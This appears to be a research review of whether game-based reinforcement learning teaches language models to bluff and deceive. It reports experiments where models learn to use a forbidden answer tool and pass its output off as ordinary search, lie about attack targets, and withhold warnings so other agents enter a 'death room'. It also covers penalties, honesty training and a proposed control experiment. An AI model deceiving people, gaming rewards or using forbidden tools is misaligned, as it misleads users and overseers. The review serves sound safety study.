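In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when a reward teaches a model to bluff. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct, and the program has a bug that the available tests miss. The model can say "correct", which no test can prove, and collect a reward b. Or it can say "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail. This earns a larger reward r, but only if the input exposes the bug.

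If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average and the bluff always earns b. In a group of n answers to the same question, of which k are bluffs, the average advantages are

A(bluff) = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

A(attempt) = k/n × (pr − b).

Training therefore favours honesty when pr is greater than b, or

pr/b > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this mainly on logic puzzles with the same structure. The model had to determine whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. It could earn b by answering "derivable" without a valid proof. On puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow, it could earn r by answering that it didn't and correctly listing everything that did follow.

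In one experiment, the reward for a successful honest attempt (r) was 1.39 times the reward for a bluff (b). The model's honest attempts succeeded 66% of the time, so their average reward was 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92 times that of a bluff. At first, the model gave the honest verdict on 94% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. After 160 updates, it did so on between 20% and 47% of them in all three runs.

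The researchers then gave the same model extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate to 77%. With the same rewards, the ratio was now 0.77 × 1.39 = 1.07, and all three runs ended between 78% and 82% honest. The extra training also changed the model in other ways, so the higher success rate may not explain all of the difference. But across seven combinations of model and task, honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run with a ratio above 1.

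The title refers to what happens just below the threshold. Bluffs become more common, but the remaining honest attempts also get better, because the checker rewards only the valid ones. If p rises fast enough, honest attempts start to earn more reward than bluffs before they disappear. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs, to as low as 6% in one, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

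To test whether improvement had kept the model honest, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, instead of using the checker. Getting better at the task no longer increased the reward for honest attempts, and honesty collapsed in all nine of these runs below the threshold.

Some of the bluffing came from rewarding the model for true answers. "Derivable" is the right answer when the conclusion follows, but rewarding it there made the model also say it more often where it was false. How far the effect of a reward spreads depends on the overlap between updates, which also determines whether reinforcing a poker bluff would affect a reply to a customer. Bottman and Oblomkov found that, before training, updates from the two kinds of puzzle overlapped about as much as updates within the kind where bluffing was possible.

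This shows that a model rewarded for an answer can go on giving it almost as often in cases where it is false. But the two kinds of puzzle look nearly identical and call for the same words, while a bet in poker and a sales conversation probably have much less in common.

The collapsed models gave false answers while still representing the correct ones. The researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activity to distinguish puzzles where the conclusion followed from puzzles where it didn't. The classifier still separated them well in all ten collapsed models they applied it to, so they have some justification for calling the false answers bluffing.

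The main difference from self-play is that b never changes, so a bluff gets the same reward no matter how often the model bluffs. In self-play, a bluff gets less reward as the opponent learns to call it, so bluffing is less likely to take over. Training against a fixed opponent, as He and colleagues did in their hidden-role games, is closer to having a fixed b.

### When the reward misses part of what the model did

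A reward can also encourage deception when it depends on an incomplete view of the model's actions. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to succeed at tasks where the evaluator saw only part of what happened. In a question-answering task, the models had a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. In role-playing conversations, they played professionals with a hidden motive or a past mistake that a user asked about.

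When an evaluator's rating sets the reward, worse behavior can win if the evaluator overrates it by enough. Suppose honest work is worth 0.6 and the evaluator rates it correctly, while cheating is worth 0.2. If the evaluator overrates cheating by 0.4 or more, cheating will look at least as good as honest work, and reinforcement learning will then tend to find the cheating.

The paper reports that training for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks, but its results show this only for the forbidden answer tool. The table gives the rates before and after reinforcement learning.

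| Model | Used the forbidden tool | Used it and passed the result off as ordinary search | Deceived the user in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 88% → 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 81% → 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 5.2% | 69% → 31% |

The increase in the first column is very large, but using a forbidden tool is closer to cheating than to lying. All three models also misrepresented where an answer came from more often after training, though still much less often than they used forbidden tools. In role-play, where the models could deceive a person through what they said, the rate of deception hardly changed in two models and fell by more than half in the third. In the third task, a simulated shop, the models used restricted tools less often after training, about once per task, but almost never succeeded without them.

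We can learn less about games from these results than the word "game" in the title suggests. In poker, the game engine has access to both players' cards and scores the result correctly. A bluff misleads the opponent, and it earns reward because the designers chose to reward winning. A developer could fix the question-answering task by checking which tools the model used, but a complete record of every poker hand wouldn't reduce the reward for bluffing.

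Rewarding success doesn't always teach deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the customer-service training didn't clearly change the lying rate. The outcome seems to depend on how much more reward deception earns than honesty, and on whether the model discovers deception early enough for training to reinforce it.

### Permission to lie in a game

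Permitting a bad habit during training may limit how far it spreads, but permitting lies during play seems to make models lie more. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini compete in a game about industry, war and a shared environment. Each player could announce whom it would attack next, and the researchers compared the announcement with what the player did. They didn't train the model.

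When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements turned out to be false, compared with 65% when it said lying was allowed. Most of the increase came from players naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Players promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases, with or without permission to lie.

The 44% probably overstates how much the players lied. The researchers counted every mismatch between an announcement and the next action, so a player that changed its plan when a better target appeared would count as lying. But changes of plan can't easily explain the increase, because they should have been about as common in both conditions.

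Permission to deceive made a smaller difference in the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception*, where false claims were already common without it. Six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round contests when the instructions didn't mention deception, and in 90% to 98% when they allowed it. Permission also increased the density of false claims in the bids, but didn't consistently help the models win more contracts.

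On KnownLieBench, the customer-service test, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied readily when told to but much less when it only had an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied often in both cases. How a model behaves when a game permits lying may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when nobody mentions lying.

All of these models had already been through post-training, where their developers may have rewarded deception without intending to. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested leading models in a new game and found that all of them behaved deceptively, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. The paper speculates that the models learned to deceive through such unintended rewards and would do so wherever the incentives were similar. It also found that two methods developed outside games to make models more honest worked in this one. This is evidence that honesty can carry over into a game from other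 training, which makes it more plausible that deception learned in a game could carry over to other settings.

### What to expect from permitted bluffing

These results make it unlikely that a model would become broadly malicious just from learning to bluff in a game that allows it. Cheating without permission had weak effects in most of the open models, and permission often reduced them. Such games permit bluffing from the start, and most of the models trained on them are smaller than those in these experiments.

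Bluffing is more likely to spread to situations that resemble the game. Permitting the rewarded behaviour during training doesn't remove it, and the inoculated models still hacked whenever they could. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that any wider misbehaviour would also be most likely to appear in response to prompts like those in training. A game-trained model might therefore be honest about medicine or history but misleading about the lowest price it would accept. The model trained by He and colleagues became evasive in conversations of roughly this type.

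The comparison between games and inoculation prompts is weakest on permission. With an inoculation prompt, developers tell the model explicitly that a particular trick is acceptable in this training, while a model trained on a game usually has to infer this from the rules. It might learn that bluffing is fine among players who have all agreed to it. It might instead learn that misleading the other side is fine whenever it has been given a goal, and then treat a customer as an opponent. In that case, the model would carry both the tactic and the belief that it is permitted beyond the game, and could deceive people without showing any of the signs of defiance that tests for emergent misalignment are designed to detect.

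Reward hacking also gives a model little practice in dealing with people. A model can end a program before its tests run without considering what anyone else believes, but it can't lie well in Werewolf that way. The coding experiments can suggest whether a rewarded trick changes a model's general character, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model that has practised misleading listeners for hundreds of updates will keep doing it.

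## Choosing games and rewards with honesty in mind

A developer who wants the reasoning gains without giving the model practice at deceiving can change the games, the roles the model plays or the reward, or can add separate honesty training. Leaving out the games that reward concealment seems to lower a small model's scores on reasoning tests by at most about three points. Penalties for deception and honesty training have both made other models much less deceptive, but researchers don't appear to have tried either on a model trained through game self-play.

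### Games with nothing to hide

The simplest choice is to train only on mathematics problems, which have no opponent to mislead. Liu and colleagues' mathematics training added 12.0 points to Qwen3-4B-Base's average, and self-play afterwards brought the gain to 14.1, about two points more than mathematics alone.

A developer who wants to use games can still avoid the ones that reward concealment. The table compares the gains from different games for two models. The figures for Qwen3-4B-Base are the gains Liu and colleagues found across eight reasoning tests. Qwen3-4B had already been trained for reasoning, and its figures are averages of the gains Yuan and colleagues found when the model worked alone, in debate and in cooperation.

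| Training | Hidden information | Misleading others helps to win | Gain, Qwen3-4B-Base | Gain, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | No | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Mini Hanabi | Yes | No | – | 1.7 |
| Kuhn Poker | Yes | Yes | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Simple Negotiation | Yes | Yes | 6.0 | – |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | In poker | In poker | 7.3 | – |
| All three games in the study | In two | In one or two | 10.5 | 2.9 |

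The base model scored 2.1 points higher after training on poker than after training on tic-tac-toe, but the whole lead came from the three smallest tests, AMC and two years of AIME. Both trained models averaged 50.4 on the other five tests. The tic-tac-toe model's scores on the small tests correspond to whole numbers of problems (3 of 30, 4 of 30 and 22 of 40), so they may come from a single attempt at each problem, while the poker model's scores look like averages over many attempts.

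The comparison between Mini Hanabi and Kuhn Poker is more useful for this question, because both games have hidden information but only poker rewards exploiting it. They produced the same average gain, but they differ in other ways too. A Hanabi pair can earn up to four points, one card at a time, while a poker player wins at most two chips, all at the end. The games also differ in length, so the same number of games gives a model different amounts of practice.

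Chance may matter as much as any of this. On a normalised scale, Yuan and colleagues' tic-tac-toe model scored 50 at Mini Hanabi, which it hadn't practised, and their poker model scored 45, but a model trained on both games scored only 24. It's hard to see why two games that each help would do so much worse together, so single runs probably vary a lot. Liu and colleagues repeated their three-game training with three random seeds, and the average score was within about half a point of 44.5 each time, but they didn't repeat the single-game runs.

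The strongest argument for keeping games that reward concealment is that models trained on a combination of games do best. The base model scored 3.2 points higher after training on all three games than after training on tic-tac-toe alone. Adding poker to tic-tac-toe brought no improvement until the researchers also added negotiation. Since negotiation alone was the weakest of the three, variety probably helped more than practice at concealment. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the three-game model also trained on three times as many games per update as the single-game models, which could account for some of its lead.

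The missing experiment is to train a model on a varied set of games that don't reward misleading anyone. Yuan and colleagues removed Hanabi from their mixture and kept poker, but didn't try the reverse. Li and colleagues' method for generating board games could supply dozens of suitable games, and larger boards would also avoid the constant draws that make tic-tac-toe poor training.

Such a set would remove the reward for deceiving, but not necessarily the ability. The model Liu and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe still became much better at the game Truth and Deception, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained only on open games is bad at deceiving.

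### Training only the villagers

Hidden-role games reward deception mainly on one side, so a developer can keep the game and train only the other side. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* includes an October 2026 experiment of this kind. In nine-player Werewolf, a single model played every villager, each with only that villager's private information. Training rewarded the model for identifying hidden roles accurately and for moving the group's votes towards useful targets. The werewolves often lied to the model, but training never reinforced their turns.

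The villagers won about 10% of games at the start of training and at least 95% near the end. The trained model then played 100 games against each of nine werewolf models and won between 72% and 96% of them, with the lowest rate against Kimi-K2.5. Other players voted as it intended between 58% and 73% of the time. Its skill seems to work against new opponents, unlike the hidden side's play in He and colleagues' work.

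Raters who didn't know which model they were judging gave complete games an average of 2.5 out of 5 after training, up from 1.4. Their scores for influence and coordination rose from 1.5 to 2.7. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but some of the ratings may have come from a language model, Qwen3.7-Plus. That model appears to have been a rater, and the paper repeats the analysis without the games in which it had played the werewolves.

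A villager can pursue its honest aims by lying. If it falsely claims to be the Seer and the group then votes out a real werewolf, it earns the same reward for influence as it would for a truthful argument. The researchers measured whether the model's beliefs were correct and whether others followed it, but not whether its speeches were true.

The same kind of reward can directly train a model to deceive. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of the game, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and is on the werewolf's team. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models in this role for drawing votes to an innocent player the models chose. That player's share of the votes rose by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

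A reward for persuasion can increase influence without making the beliefs behind it any truer, according to the paper's discussion. An agent that persuades others before working out the truth can lead its own side to the wrong target. In an experiment with prompts, Qwen3-4B's win rate as the good side fell from 21% to 12% when the researchers asked it to plan how to influence others. When they also asked it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, it won 34%.

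None of the paper's results concern mathematics or honesty outside games, so any loss in reasoning is unknown. Training only one side may also be harder to combine with self-play. A developer could let one model play both sides and leave the werewolves' turns out of the update, but the werewolves would then improve only as a side effect of training the villagers, who might soon win too easily to learn much.

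### Penalising false beliefs

A developer can also make deception cost something. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model to persuade a buyer to view a house without misleading them about it. They measured deception by *belief misalignment*, which is how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before it:

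R = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

Here φ lists the facts about the house, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation are b₀ and bₙ, written as probabilities. The bars mean adding up the differences between belief and fact, and n is the number of messages the seller sends. A second language model plays the buyer and reports the beliefs.

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer starts out 50% sure that it has each. The total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The seller remarks that there is plenty of room for a car, and the buyer becomes 90% sure that there is a garage. The error rises to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so belief misalignment is 0.4, even though the seller said nothing false. The measure is therefore well suited to steering and other partial lies, which a count of falsehoods misses.

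However, averaging this measure over messages can hide a deception. If the seller then truthfully mentions the garden and the buyer becomes certain of it, the error drops to 0.9. Belief misalignment averages −0.05 over the two messages, so the seller looks honest despite the false impression about the garage. Anyone who uses this measure as a reward should also check each fact separately, or a model could learn to offset one useful deception with several harmless truths.

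Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measure with 20 people's ratings of 60 conversations. The measure had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings, while a count of false statements had a correlation of 0.61.

The next table shows how training changed a small Llama model. Both measures run from 0 to 1. KTO and PPO are reinforcement learning methods.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
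| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-following version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, penalising misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, penalising misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper reports a 77.6% reduction in deception, based on a score of 0.11 compared with 0.49 for the instruction-following model. The exact percentage means little, because the raw measure can be negative and the percentage depends on where the rescaled measure puts zero. Still, PPO produced by far the lowest misalignment of any method.

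The task reward fell by almost a quarter, though the researchers don't consider the loss significant. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, since the task reward fell just as much when KTO rewarded only task success. Training the model to imitate filtered conversations cut misalignment by 40% without reducing the task reward, so a developer might start there.

The researchers trained and tested the penalty only on the house-viewing task, and published no scores for mathematics or other reasoning. The penalty would fit Simple Negotiation fairly well, because the game engine stores what each player values and could compare that with what the opponent believes. But the developer would need a model to estimate those beliefs, and would lose some of the reliability that made games attractive.

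The penalty makes less sense in poker, where perfect play includes bluffing. If both players became honest, every bet would reveal a strong card and neither would have much left to work out. A developer who dislikes bluffing would probably do better to choose another game.

### Adding honesty training

Developers can train a model for honesty without changing the games. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

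The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests designed by other researchers, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did clearly worse on three. Even when the extra conversations were all about health, the model improved on tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%.

This suggests that a small share of honesty training could offset some of what a model learns from deceptive games, even if the developer doesn't anticipate every situation. The improvements also partly survived later training on bad medical advice, which is a reason to try honesty training before the games as well as after them. But the 53 tests covered safety, health and related behaviour, so they don't show whether the 5% would reduce gains in mathematics. The extra conversations could also leave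 deception intact in game-like situations, as good examples did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

*Four Bridges*, published in November 2026, tested whether honesty training carries over into a game. Four agents choose among three rooms that hold food and a fourth, the "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two who share score 1 each, and a larger group scores nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

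Eight leading models took turns as the informed agent and were not told to deceive. Their average deception rate was 73%, under a broad definition that includes staying silent while another agent heads for the death room. Usually the informed agent either stayed silent in this way or proposed the death room to another agent. The researchers classified its main behaviour as making a false statement in only one of 392 games, so a test that looked only for lies would have found almost nothing.

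When the researchers told every agent that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Being asked a direct question made most models honest but led others to lie, and the number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42. In 39 of those games, the informed agent denied knowing anything.

The researchers then tried two methods to reduce deception in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that deceived in 86% of games. The first added an *honesty steering vector*, a pattern associated with honest answers, to the model's internal activity as it ran. The model deceived in 67% of games at the weakest of four strengths and in none at the strongest. The second method, *adversarial honesty training*, fine-tunes a model towards honest answers while disturbing its inputs, so that the honesty doesn't depend on exact wording. It reduced deception to 6%.

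Teams that included one or two of the same researchers had developed both methods on other tasks. Honesty therefore carried over into a game, but this doesn't show that habits learned in a game carry over to other settings as easily.

The informed agent earned fewer points when it was more honest. It had a food room to itself in 80% of games before treatment, 27% with the strongest steering and 37% after adversarial training. The other agents benefited. At least one of them entered the death room in 92% of games before treatment, and none did with the strongest steering.

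The effect of steering on reasoning is less clear. The model played with its extended reasoning switched off and could write only 300 characters of private notes. In earlier checks without that limit, stronger steering made the notes more repetitive. A developer who trained a model on games to improve its reasoning would need to measure how much of the improvement remains under steering. Adversarial training may be the safer option because it doesn't interfere with the model while it runs.

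### What to measure

A developer needs several measurements, because a model can improve on one and get worse on another. These include how often the model states something it knows to be false when it has a reason to, and how often it avoids the truth without lying. *Four Bridges* has a useful way to record the second, with separate categories for luring someone, withholding a warning, and offering to take a risk but then avoiding it. Missed or unreadable replies should have their own category, so that a broken model doesn't look evasive.

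The third measurement is how often deception succeeds. The listener should be the same model throughout, and the test should also include true statements, because a trained model that has become more persuasive in general will be believed more often whether or not it is lying. If the listener believes only its lies more often, the trained model has become better at deception specifically.

The tests should include both game-like and other situations, since a habit of deceiving may appear only in the game-like ones. The developer should repeat the tests several times during training, because tactics can appear and then disappear, as the copied accusations did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

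### A test with control groups

No published experiment separates the effect of practising deception from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. An experiment comparing five groups of models could do so. All five would start from the same saved model, use the same training method, and generate about the same amount of text during training. The last column gives the likely explanation if honesty changes as much in a control group as in the first group.

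| Group | Training | Likely cause of an equal change |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side | Werewolves and Insider, in the deceptive roles | – |
| Majority side | The same games, in the other roles | Hidden-role games, whichever side the model plays |
| Cooperative games | Mini Hanabi and similar games | Reasoning about what others know |
| Open board games | Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and similar games | Playing games of any kind |
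| Mathematics | Problems with known answers | Reinforcement learning in general |

The comparison between the first two groups matters most, because their rules, vocabulary and opponents are the same. The comparison is imperfect, since a Seer sometimes has reason to hide too. The researchers should skip imitation of stronger models, which can change honesty before reinforcement learning begins. They should also train extra copies of the first two groups through self-play, in case training against a fixed opponent produces different habits.

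One run per group wouldn't be enough. Suppose the measured lying rates of runs within a group have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five runs per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 3.2 points.

A 10-point difference would then be hard to attribute to chance, but a 5-point difference wouldn't. Each run would also need several hundred test conversations. With about 330 per model, a researcher comparing two models would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 25% to 35%, if the conversations were independent. Repeating the same few scenarios would give less information.

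Tests at the start and after 60, 120, 180 and 240 updates would show whether a change lasts. The researchers should choose the point for the main comparison in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards. At each point, they should also test the models on mathematics, to see whether the runs that gain most in reasoning also change most in honesty.

The five main groups would require 25 runs. If each took as long as Liu and colleagues' training of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 25 would take about 26 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Hidden-role games involve more players and longer conversations, so the runs would take longer than that, but a university laboratory could still do them.
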